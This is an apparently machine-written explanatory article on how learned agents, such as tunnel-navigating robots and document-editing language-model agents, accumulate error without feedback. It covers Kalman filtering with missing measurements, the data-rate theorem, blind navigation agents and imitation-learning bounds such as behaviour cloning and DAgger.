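# How learned agents accumulate error when feedback or correction is unavailable

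## What it means to act without feedback

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses one action after another using a rule it acquired from data, rather than one an engineer wrote. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and language models that operate software. These agents constantly make small mistakes, but most do little harm because the next camera frame or a user's complaint shows what went wrong in time to fix it. Without that information, errors accumulate, because the agent builds its next action on the result of its last mistake, and the action after that on the result of both. Navigators call this drift. People who train robots from human demonstrations call it compounding errors, as language model researchers now do too.

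Feedback here means information about the actual result of past actions that reaches the agent while it can still use it. An accident report that arrives the next morning may help the engineers, but it comes too late for the robot to act on. Learned agents depend on feedback during training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two common ways of supplying it. A human expert scores the agent's behaviour with rewards, or the expert demonstrates the task and the training algorithm reduces the difference between the agent's behaviour and the demonstration. Once the agent is deployed, the expert is no longer there to correct it.

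### A robot in a tunnel, an agent with a file

A delivery robot crossing a city gets its position from navigation satellites. When its route enters a tunnel, the signal stops, and the robot has to continue on its own estimate of where it is. *Odyssey* (Kurda, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of car journeys recorded partly to study this problem, including drives through tunnels and indoor parking garages. In these places, a vehicle has only its motion sensors: a gyroscope for turning, an accelerometer, and perhaps counters on the wheels. *Olfactory Inertial Odometry* (2025) defines odometry as the use of such data to estimate a robot's position over time. Dead reckoning works out the current position from previous positions and current estimates of velocity and other motion. Each new position is the old one plus an estimated movement, so any error in the old position carries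 over into the new one.

A laser scanner can't always measure how far a vehicle has travelled. One of the routes that Kurda and colleagues drove runs through a short city tunnel with no features that a scanner could use to track the car's progress along it. The scanner can still measure the car's distance from each wall. This helps because sideways error, as *BEV-ODOM2* (2025) points out, determines whether a vehicle drifts out of its path. Lengthwise error is less serious, though it can make a delivery robot take the wrong exit.

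In the other case, a user gives a language-model agent a file, asks for twenty edits in a row, and reads nothing until the last one is finished. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulates this kind of work. One test document is a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger, and the edits include splitting it into separate files by expense category, merging those files again in date order, and converting the amounts to euros. Each edit runs in a new session, where the model receives the current documents and an instruction but no record of earlier versions. The researchers gave each edit an exact inverse, so a flawless model would restore the original, and they can measure the damage by comparing the result with it. The model has no access to that comparison, and many users would not make one either, since people who delegate work may, as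 Laban and colleagues note, lack the time or expertise to review it.

### The working vocabulary

A policy is the rule that maps the information an agent has to its next action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the simplest version, a table with one action for every state of the world. A learned policy replaces the table with a neural network. The robot's policy takes in sensor readings and a position estimate and outputs wheel speeds. The file-editing agent's policy takes in documents and an instruction and outputs edited documents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, distinguishes the agent, in the sense of its policy, from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the tools, stores the files and retries failed steps. The distinction matters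 because a designer can often add a check to the harness without changing the network.

A learned model, which many researchers call a world model, is a network trained to predict the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It differs from a policy, which chooses the action. The tunnel robot could use a learned model to predict where a given wheel command will take it on this floor, then feed that prediction back in to predict the step after that. Chen and colleagues describe phone agents that predict the outcome of an action before taking it. Despite the similar name, the language model in the file-editing case serves as a policy.

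A robot without access to its true position must act on an estimate, and a single best guess can be a poor one. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine an office robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Averaging the two positions would put it on a floor where it probably is not. Their agent instead keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, given everything the agent has done and observed.

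Their small example shows how the numbers move. Four squares lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A command to move east or west works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way; at either end of the row, it stays put if there is nowhere to go. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each square except the goal, and moves east. Spreading those thirds according to the odds gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. But the agent does not observe the goal, so the 0.333 drops to zero and the rest scales up to 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not observe the goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. It is now fairly sure that it is at the far right, beyond the goal, on the strength of two moves and two uneventful observations. In symbols, for an action *a* and an observation *o*,

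b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

where b is the old belief, b′ the new one, T the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and O the probability of the observation in s′. The divisor only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Without informative observations, the formula reduces to the sum. The agent can still use T to predict, but if T is slightly wrong, nothing in the formula will correct it. The robot has this problem when it estimates its progress along the tunnel. The file-editing agent can be described in the same terms, although nobody writes down its probabilities. It has the full current text but has to guess what the original contained and what the user would accept.

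A task's horizon is the number of steps it takes, so a task of twenty edits has a horizon of twenty. For a vehicle, the number depends on how much time counts as one step. Kurda and colleagues' drive through the city tunnel lasts about 305 seconds and their laser scanner turns ten times a second, so the drive takes about 3,050 steps if each scan counts as one. People also speak of an *agent's* horizon, meaning the longest task it can complete at a stated success rate. They often measure that task by the time a skilled human would need for it.

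A control textbook from Pearson defines a controller as open loop if it computes its action without measuring the output it is controlling, and closed loop if it measures that output and uses the measurement. For learned agents, open loop means acting without new observations, and closed loop means acting on fresh ones at every step. The same agent can be closed loop on one output and open loop on another. The tunnel robot can run closed loop on its distance from the walls while running open loop on its progress along the tunnel. The file-editing agent reads the current text before each edit, so it runs closed loop on the contents of the file, but it runs open loop on whether those contents are correct.

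The last distinction is between per-step error, which is introduced at a single step, and accumulated error, which is the total deviation after many steps. Suppose the robot misjudges its heading by one degree at the mouth of the tunnel and then measures every later movement perfectly, with nothing to correct its course. Its per-step error is zero from the second step on, but after 100 metres its position estimate is about 1.7 metres off to one side. Similarly, if the file-editing agent drops one reimbursement while splitting the ledger, the total will be wrong even if it converts the currency and adds up the columns correctly. Accumulated error can also shrink. If the user's next instruction is to delete the whole reimbursement category, the missing entry no longer matters.

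### Three situations that look alike

"No feedback" covers three different predicaments, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, the agent has no observations of the thing it needs to track. The tunnel robot, for example, has a gyroscope and can see the walls, but it receives no measurement of its position along the tunnel. The formal setting that Kaelbling and colleagues use, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), covers this case and milder ones in which observations are noisy or ambiguous.

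The file-editing agent, by contrast, has observations but no correction signal. A correction signal is feedback that includes the right action or answer, such as an expert's label. A reward is weaker because it grades an action without supplying the better one. The file-editing agent gets neither. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes POMDPs, in which the agent cannot fully observe the state of the world, from monitored processes, in which it may be unable to observe the reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent no longer receives them. They list ordinary reasons for this: people have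 limited time, hardware fails, instruments cover only part of a site, and a reward that was available in training may be inaccessible once the agent is in use.

More experience does not necessarily help. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent choosing between three directions. Up leads to gold and right leads to a snake. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which, so it would still not know after going left a thousand times.

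Correction may also be available but expensive, late or rare. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) studies agents that incur a cost for each observation, with examples from deep-sea and planetary robots, materials design and medicine. The agent decides how many times to repeat an action before taking the next measurement. If it skips a measurement, it has to act on stale information or an estimate. Observing a reward can carry a cost too. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes agents that can take a dedicated "ask" action to see a reward, or must first reach and press a button. The paper also separates hidden rewards from sparse ones, which are easy to confuse. In a sparse-reward task, the agent observes a reward at every step, and even though that reward is nearly always zero, it still gives the agent information.

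Someone could pay to provide correction in both running cases, by putting markers on the tunnel wall and having a bookkeeper read the ledger after every fifth edit. A user who reads the ledger only after the twentieth edit gives no feedback on the first twenty edits in the sense used here, although the twenty-first might benefit.

### Where unfamiliar inputs come from

A learned policy is most reliable on inputs like those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those it was trained on, and it has two separate causes.

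One reason an agent meets unfamiliar conditions is that the world has changed since training. A robot's wheels may slip more on a wet tunnel floor than they did in training, or a client may send a ledger in an unfamiliar format. The agent didn't cause these changes, and an agent that made no errors would have faced them too.

The other cause is the agent's own earlier errors. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of human drivers. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking the next, so the network learns to rely on the previous action to predict the current one. On the road, the car brakes once by mistake. Its previous action is now "brake", so it brakes again, and soon it is in a situation that no human driver in the recordings got into. The paper calls this a feedback loop,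 but it uses "feedback" in a different sense from this section, to mean that the agent's actions come back as its inputs, whether or not anything tells the agent that it has gone wrong.

When the world changes, the new conditions last for at least a while, so engineers can record the wet floor and train on the recordings. When the agent causes the shift itself, the situations it meets depend on its policy, so retraining the policy changes the situations too. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem. The agent may also be unable to tell the two causes apart. If the ledger is garbled at the start of the ninth edit, there may be no sign of whether the user wrote it that way or the agent garbled it in the third.

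### The design question

Whoever builds such an agent has to decide whether to put effort into making each step more accurate or into catching errors after the agent has made them. In the tunnel, Kurda and colleagues write, more accurate sensors can reduce drift, but it cannot be eliminated without measurements to known landmarks. The main gyroscopes in the earlier car datasets they compare have a bias instability (roughly, how far the sensor's zero point wanders) of between 0.05 and 20 degrees per hour. Theirs is rated at 0.001 degrees per hour, and even that leaves some drift.

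The other route is to supply landmarks. *Conceptual Evaluation of Deep Visual Stereo Odometry* (2025) concerns a robot that monitors radiation in particle-accelerator tunnels, where the researchers set up markers 18 metres apart in a straight line. The correction procedure uses only the markers' spacing and straightness, not their position in the tunnel, so it can tie the robot's track to the row but may leave the whole track offset. Even this partial feedback provides a reference outside the robot, which a better gyroscope cannot. For the ledger, the equivalent choice is between a model that makes fewer mistakes per edit and a check on the result, such as a reviewer or a comparison against a saved copy of the original.

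Acting with feedback is not always better than acting without it. The usual argument for feedback is that designers are uncertain about the system they control, which is the reason Antsaklis (2011) gives for using it in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*. But according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a control textbook, feedback can make a system unstable if engineers use it badly, and it lets sensor noise into the system's behaviour. It can also take time. In Kaelbling and colleagues' example, a robot that stops to ask the way arrives later. Spencer and colleagues observe that human experts often cannot provide corrections while the agent is running.

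Chen and colleagues argue that the outcome of a long task depends more on how well the system notices and recovers from failure than on the quality of each step. In the same survey, they concede that a long unattended run rules out the standard safeguard, a person who reviews every action before it takes effect. A designer who relies on catching errors therefore has to decide beforehand what will detect them and how that check will get information the agent lacks.

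## How error grows in a state that is not observed

When the tunnel robot loses its satellite signal, its estimated position begins to part from its true one. How fast this happens depends on how much error each step adds, and on what becomes of the error that is already there. The simplest equation that keeps the two apart is

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b + w(t)

where e(t) is the accumulated error after t steps. The last two terms make up the per-step error. The bias b is the same at every step, as when a worn wheel is slightly smaller than the software assumes. The noise w(t) is random, averages zero and has no connection from one step to the next, like small slips on a rough floor. The factor a is the system's own amplification, the multiple of an existing error that survives into the next step. There is no term for measurements because none arrive.

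In dead reckoning, *a* is exactly 1 because an old error carries over unchanged. It can differ from 1 only if a force on the robot depends on the robot's position. Suppose the wall sensors have failed and the quantity being tracked is the robot's distance from the tunnel's centre line. A robot that strays to one side rolls part of the way back if the floor is shaped like a shallow gutter, so *a* is below 1, but it rolls further out if the floor has a hump along the middle, so *a* is above 1.

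Start with no error at the tunnel mouth and leave out the noise for now. The error is b after one step, ab + b after two, and a²b + ab + b after three. After n steps it is

e(n) = b·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = b·(aⁿ − 1) ÷ (a − 1)

or simply nb when a = 1. Now give the robot a bias of 1 cm per step and let it run for 100 steps. For a = 0.9 the error levels off at about 10 cm, because at that size the tenth that disappears at each step equals the centimetre that arrives. For a = 1 it reaches 1 m. For a = 1.1 it passes 1 m after about 25 steps, and by step 100 the formula gives roughly 1.4 km. A real robot would have hit the wall long before that, so the last figure only means that the estimate became worthless early on. Halving the bias halves all three figures but doesn't change how any of them grows.

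The value of a also determines which steps matter most. With a = 0.9, the last ten steps supply about two thirds of the final error, because each error shrinks over time. Control theorists call a system incrementally stable when any two of its trajectories draw together in this way. With a = 1.1, the first centimetre of error grows to about 125 m by the end.

### Bias against noise

Noise does less damage than bias because random errors partly cancel. What adds up from step to step is the variance, the average squared error. If each step contributes noise with variance q, the variance V of the accumulated error follows

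V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + q

With a = 1 this gives V = nq after n steps, so the typical error, the square root of V, grows with the square root of n. Noise of 1 cm per step leaves the robot about 10 cm off position after 100 steps, while a bias of the same size leaves it 1 m off. After 10,000 steps the errors are 1 m and 100 m.

| Amplification a | Error after 100 steps, bias of 1 cm per step | Typical error after 100 steps, noise of 1 cm per step |
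|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 cm | 2.3 cm |
| 1 | 1 m | 10 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.4 km | 300 m |

In the bottom row, cancellation hardly helps, because the first few random errors grow so much that later ones are too small to offset them.

Small biases matter in dead reckoning because the error they cause grows faster than the error from random noise. A bias of 1 mm per step typically causes as much error after 100 steps as random noise of 1 cm per step, and more after that. An engineer can measure a steady bias while the satellites are still in view and subtract it, but any remaining bias causes an error that grows in proportion to the number of steps. The square-root law for noise also depends on the errors being independent. If the wheels slip the same way throughout a long stretch of wet floor, those slips act as a bias over that stretch.

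Turning errors are worse because they cause a sideways error that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the robot moves 1 m per step and its gyroscope has a bias of 0.01 degrees per step. After 100 steps its heading is off by one degree, and the heading error has added to the sideways error at every step. The sideways error is about 0.9 m after 100 steps and 3.5 m after 200. When an error in one quantity adds to the error in another, the number a becomes a matrix A, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which particular combinations of errors grow at each step. Here both eigenvalues are exactly 1, but the error still grows faster than the linear rate in the table's middle row.

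### What a Kalman filter does between measurements

A Kalman filter is the standard way to maintain a belief state when the system is linear and the noise follows a bell curve. It stores a best estimate and the variance P of that estimate's error. At each step it predicts by moving the estimate according to the model and replacing P with a²P + q. When a measurement arrives, it corrects the estimate by shifting it towards the measured value, and reduces P to P·r ÷ (P + r), where r is the variance of the sensor's error. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives the version for measurements that may go missing. This filter skips the correction when no measurement arrives, and its estimate is still the best that can be computed from the data that did arrive.

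For the tunnel robot with a = 1 and noise of 1 cm, P grows by 1 cm² per step, so after 100 steps the filter gives a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the robot then passes a marker that it can locate to within 5 cm, that single measurement reduces P from 100 to 20 cm², a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm.

That calculation assumes that the model is right. If there is also a bias of 1 cm per step that the model omits, then after 100 steps the robot is about 1 m out while the filter still gives 10 cm. The true error is ten standard deviations, and nothing in the calculation reveals it. The marker only partly corrects this, because a filter that has become overconfident without measurements gives too little weight to the next one. Here it moves the estimate only four fifths of the way to the measured position (P ÷ (P + r) = 100 ÷ 125), which leaves an error of about 20 cm with a stated standard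 deviation of 4.5 cm.

### How often measurements have to arrive

When a robot loses measurements, it usually loses only some of them, because a radio link drops packets or, as Park and Sahai (2013) note in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, something blocks the sensor. In 2004 Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues modelled this by letting each measurement arrive with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. They found that an unstable system has a critical value of p below which the filter's mean squared error grows without limit.

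A short proof by Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, shows where the critical value comes from when there is one quantity to track and a is above 1. A measurement that gets through brings the variance down to a level that depends on the sensor, however large the variance was beforehand. After that, what counts is the number of steps since the last measurement. The chance that it is exactly j is (1 − p)ʲ·p, and j steps without a measurement multiply the variance by roughly a²ʲ. To get the average, one adds up chance times variance over every possible j. Each term in that sum is about a²(1 − p) times the one before, so the sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

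p > 1 − 1 ÷ a²

To keep its mean squared error bounded, the robot must receive more than about 17% of its measurements when a = 1.1 and more than 75% when a = 2. For plain dead reckoning, where a = 1, the threshold is zero, so any positive chance of a marker at each step keeps the error bounded, though the bound will be large if markers are rare.

A bounded error can be large for an unstable system too. If a = 1.1, noise is 1 cm per step, and each measurement that arrives resets the standard deviation to 1 cm, Censi's sum gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.6 cm when half the measurements arrive and 5.6 cm when 20% do. At 17.5%, just above the threshold, the error is 24 cm, so a robot designed only to clear the threshold would perform poorly.

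The threshold also depends on how error is measured. If the designer uses the average size of the error rather than the average of its square, each missed step multiplies the error by a instead of a², and Censi's condition becomes p > 1 − 1 ÷ a. That is about 9% for a = 1.1 and 50% for a = 2. So with a = 2 and 60% of measurements arriving, the mean error is finite but the mean squared error is infinite, because of rare long gaps. The chance of ten missed measurements in a row is 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000. Ten doublings make the error about 1,000 times larger, which at those odds adds little to the mean error. The squared error becomes about a million times larger, which adds far more to the mean squared error, and longer gaps add even more.

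Censi concludes that the critical probability need not mark any change in how the system behaves. He shows that other reasonable ways of averaging uncertainty give other thresholds, or none. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) reach a compatible result by a different method. Under standard conditions, with any arrival probability above zero, the filter's variance settles into a fixed long-run distribution, although below the threshold that distribution may have an infinite mean. They also object to using the mean as a measure because it doesn't describe fluctuations, which could make the estimate unusable for long periods. This objection seems right for a robot in a tunnel, because once the robot has hit the wall, it makes no difference whether the formula gives an error of 1 m or 1 km. The chance that the error exceeds the clearance is more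 useful, and the designer can calculate it from the distribution of gaps between observations.

With several quantities to track, the largest eigenvalue usually sets the threshold. Mo and Sinopoli prove that the critical probability is 1 − 1 ÷ |λ|², where λ is the largest eigenvalue, unless the sensor cannot tell apart combinations of errors that grow at the same rate. In their example, one quantity doubles at every step, another doubles and changes sign, and the only sensor reads their sum. The general formula gives a threshold of 75% of measurements, but this system needs 94%. Because of the sign change, two readings an even number of steps apart carry the same combination of the two quantities, so the filter needs a pair an odd number of steps apart to separate them. Park and Sahai found a simple remedy for physical systems that run in continuous time, which is to take measurements at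 randomly varied intervals. This breaks the pattern and lowers the threshold to the value set by the largest eigenvalue.

### How much information each measurement has to carry

These results treat a measurement as a number with unlimited decimal places. The data-rate theorem asks how few bits of feedback an unstable system can manage with. Park and Sahai credit it to Baillieul and to Tatikonda and colleagues, who studied a controller that receives its measurements over a perfectly reliable link with limited capacity. The link must carry at least

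R = Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step

where the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues, those larger than 1 in size. That rate is also sufficient. The first proofs assumed disturbances of limited size, and Nair later extended the theorem to bell-curve noise.

Suppose the only unknown quantity is the robot's position along a tunnel, and the controller can narrow it to a stretch 1 m long. One step later, amplification has stretched that range to *a* metres. One bit of feedback, reporting which half contains the robot, halves the range. *R* bits per step divide it by 2ᴿ, so feedback keeps up with amplification only if 2ᴿ is at least *a*. For *a* = 2, that takes one bit per step. For *a* = 1.1, it takes about 0.14 bits per step, or roughly one bit every seven steps, since the range nearly doubles over seven steps. An occasional yes-or-no signal can therefore keep a mildly unstable system under control,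 provided that it is accurate and on time.

The proviso matters because, in the problem with missing measurements, the mean squared error grows without limit if too many packets go missing, however many bits each packet carries. Anant Sahai and colleagues had shown earlier that a noisy channel with enough capacity on average can fail to stabilise a system that a perfect channel of the same capacity would stabilise. Claude Shannon's standard measure of capacity ignores delay, but an error that doubles every step keeps growing while the receiver decodes the message. Sahai and colleagues proposed a different measure, anytime capacity, which accounts for delay.

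### Learned agents that navigate blind

A neural network can learn to track its own movements without an engineer supplying the model and its noise levels. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a given point in a house. The robots had no camera, touch sensor or other way to detect walls. At each step a robot could move forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps to stop within 20 cm of the goal. The researchers rewarded the robots during training for getting closer to the goal, then tested them in 18 scanned buildings that were new to them.

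The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of runs, compared with 94.0% for an agent with a depth camera that was trained on a larger set of houses. The camera mainly improved efficiency. The sighted agent scored 83% and the blind agents 62.9% on a measure that compares each route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero. The blind agents had learned to feel their way along walls. To check that this relied on memory, the researchers limited how many past steps the network could draw on. With only the current step, it almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps, or some 89 m of travel.

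The researchers then examined what the memory contained. A simple classifier could tell from the network's internal state whether the last action had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy. Another network could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The plan's overlap with the true one averaged only 32.5%, but it was much better than a plan drawn from an untrained network's memory. When the researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second blind agent and sent it over the same route, the second agent's efficiency was higher, at 85%, because it cut out the first agent's detours. The memory lost detail with age. A decoder estimating the agent's position 100 steps earlier was off by about 1 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given the memory of an unrelated run.

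These agents could not see obstacles, but at every step they received their exact position and heading relative to the start, with no noise, so their position error could not accumulate. They ran open loop only on the layout of the house. The result therefore does not show that a learned agent can do without feedback.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to real dead reckoning. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent that started with the first agent's memory but had no position or heading sensor, so it knew only which actions it had taken. It often completed trips of up to about 5 m, or twenty forward moves, but did worse on longer ones. Returning to the start was easier than repeating the outward trip, because the agent began facing directly away from where it had to go and could make progress by turning round. The test was still mild, because the simulated motors carried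 out every command exactly. Collisions are one likely source of error, since a robot that runs into a wall moves less than the 25 cm it commanded and, without a position sensor, cannot detect the shortfall.

### Cleaning up the stored position

Errors in a network's own computation can also corrupt the position it stores. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied this with a model of the rat brain in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*. Path integration is what biologists call dead reckoning, and grid cells are neurons thought to take part in it. Their network represents each point in a 1 m square as a pattern of 192 numbers, and each movement of the animal as a rotation of that pattern. They trained it on single movements and tested it on runs of 500 movements.

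After each movement, the network can look up the position whose stored pattern best matches its current one, then replace the current pattern with the exact one for that position. With this re-encoding, the average error stayed below 0.01 cm for all 500 steps. Without it, the error averaged 1.9 cm and reached 4.2 cm. In runs of 100 steps, re-encoding kept the network on course even when the researchers switched off a random half of the 192 units at every step, or added noise as large as the units' typical activity.

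This works because the valid patterns form a two-dimensional surface in a 192-dimensional space. Random noise pushes the pattern in all 192 directions, but only two of them lie along the surface. Moving the pattern back to the nearest point on the surface removes the noise in the other 190. Gao and colleagues show that the remaining mean squared position error is 2τ² ÷ s², where τ is the size of the noise in each unit and s is how far the pattern moves for each unit of distance the animal covers.

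The network re-encodes that small remainder as a valid pattern for a slightly wrong place. The next step starts from there, which is the case a = 1 again. The errors in the experiment were probably near zero partly because positions lay on a grid with points 2.5 cm apart. A leftover error of a few millimetres disappears when the network rounds to the nearest grid point. A robot in a real tunnel can be anywhere, so rounding its position would introduce a new error.

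Re-encoding also does not correct errors in the input. Gao and colleagues added noise to the stored pattern but kept the reported movements exact. If a wheel counter reads 26 cm for a movement of 25 cm, the network moves to a noise-free pattern for a place 1 cm too far along, and re-encoding leaves that pattern unchanged. It does not correct a wrong starting position either. Bias and noise in the motion sensors therefore accumulate as they do in the recursion, even when the stored pattern has no noise.

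*Sensory feedback in a bump attractor model of path integration* (Poll, Nguyen and Kilpatrick, 2015) shows that internal errors can survive too. In its model, a bump of activity on a ring of neurons represents an animal's place on a circular track. The connections between neurons preserve the bump's shape, much as re-encoding restores a pattern, but not its position. Noise makes the bump wander, and small irregularities in the connections make it drift towards a few favoured positions, even when the speed signal is perfect. Landmarks along the track can correct both kinds of error. A stronger correction always reduces the error if the animal can compare its estimate with the landmarks continuously. If landmarks come at intervals, however, strengthening the correction beyond a certain point increases the error, because the correction from the last landmark continues after it is out of date.

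## Why a policy trained by imitation drifts from its training data

The tunnel robot in the last section went off course because it could not measure its position. Even with perfect sensors, it could still go off course if it had learned to drive by copying someone. Suppose an engineer steers it through the tunnel several hundred times while it records its distance from the centre line, its heading and her steering command at every step. A network learns to predict the command from the readings. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, and it treats driving as an ordinary prediction problem. When the robot later drives alone, it has the readings but no signal to correct its steering.

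The engineer drives well, so nearly all her recordings come from within 5 cm of the centre line. If the network steers slightly too far left and the robot ends up 8 cm out, the recordings contain few examples from there, so the next command is more of a guess. A wrong guess can take the robot to 15 cm, where there are no examples. The engineer would have steered back easily, but she never strayed that far, so she never recorded how. The error added at each step therefore grows with the accumulated error, whereas in the last section's recursion it was the same however far off the robot was.

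### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much harm this drift can do. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the chance, averaged over the steps, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits during its own runs. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. If mistakes did not affect later steps, a policy with ε = 0.001 would make Tε = 0.1 mistakes on average in a run of 100 steps.

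Mistakes do have consequences, so the calculation has to allow for the worst. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and ε still applies. After that there is no guarantee, and every remaining step may cost the full 1. Write εᵢ for the chance of a mistake at step i, so that all the εᵢ together add up to Tε. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, and the extra cost at step t cannot exceed that chance. This sum is never more than Tε, and there are T steps, so

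J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 10, which it reaches only if the mistakes come at the start. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the limit is about 5, because roughly one run in ten contains a mistake and such a run loses about half its steps on average. Doubling the tunnel's length roughly quadruples the extra cost, because a run is more likely to contain a mistake and each mistake can affect more steps.

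Mistakes do compound this badly in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous output as input. If its error rate is 0.001 when the previous item is correct, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 items.

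### How DAgger brings the bound down

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples. The engineer first demonstrates the task, and a network learns from the recordings. Then the network drives the robot, and the engineer labels each state it reached with the command she would have given there. A new network learns from the earlier recordings and these labelled states together, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the early rounds, the engineer can control the robot for some of the steps, because a poor first policy may lead it into states that a better one would never reach.

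The gain depends on whether the robot can recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine that the network drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest, and compare this with a handover one step earlier. The two runs differ only in who chose the action at step t. If both would have chosen the same one, the cost is the same, and otherwise it differs by at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the tunnel to the end takes T such comparisons, which gives

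J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where ε is now the chance of a mistake in the states that the *network* visits. If the engineer can always undo a wrong turn at a total cost of 3, then ε = 0.001 and T = 100 give an extra cost of at most 0.3. If a wrong turn can wedge the robot in a drain for the rest of the run, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is back at 10.

The comparison between 10 and 0.3 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two bounds use different values of ε. A network that has to handle both the engineer's positions and off-centre ones may make more mistakes per step. If ε rises to 0.005, the bound with u = 3 is 1.5, still well below 10. DAgger's formal guarantee also depends on how well the best available policy fits all the states collected, and it requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. The engineer provides corrections by labelling states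 in every round, but once training ends, the robot drives without her.

### When the horizon drops out

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying from recordings is closer to DAgger on long tasks than the quadratic bound had led people to think. The bound starts from ε, the share of steps on which the copy is wrong, which doesn't specify how the mistakes are distributed across runs. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, they might all fall in one run out of a thousand. The average extra cost per run is then at most 0.1, because no run can cost more than 100. If the mistakes are spread over one run in ten, the average can reach 10.

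Foster and colleagues work with the chance that the expert and the copy disagree at least once during a run. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, this chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to control this chance, and the unfamiliar states the copy reaches later add no further factor of T, the number of steps in a run.

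To keep that chance small, they train the copy with log loss, which is also the standard training loss for language models. The penalty at each step is ln(1 ÷ p), where p is the probability that the copy gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, the penalties measure how probable the copy makes the expert's whole sequence of choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by no more than

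8R·ln(2|Π| ÷ δ) ÷ n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between, and R is the range of the total reward for a run. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, the shortfall is at most about 0.015. The formula does not contain the horizon, so the guarantee is the same for 100 steps as for 10,000.

Several conditions have to hold:

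- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the horizon, though no longer to its square.
- The set of candidate policies must include the expert's. Foster and colleagues call this realizability.
- The copy must use the same network at every step. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows with T and brings the horizon back.
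- The expert must not act at random. Two runs by a randomising expert differ from each other, so a disagreement no longer indicates a mistake. When each step can earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the horizon.

Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on the linear growth for every task, even if the expert can recover from any mistake while losing 1 unit of reward. DAgger can still help on particular tasks. In one of the paper's examples, the rule for the expert's first action is very hard to learn, but correcting a mistake at the second step is easy to learn. A policy trained only on recordings has to learn the hard rule, while one trained with DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it.

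The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained copies of a simulated two-legged walker and of an agent that plays the Atari game Beamrider, giving each copy the same network architecture as its expert. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more in total. Each copy's shortfall in reward relative to its expert did not grow with longer runs for the walker, and it shrank slightly for Beamrider. The shortfall did grow in a task where the network had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings.

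### Exponential growth with continuous actions

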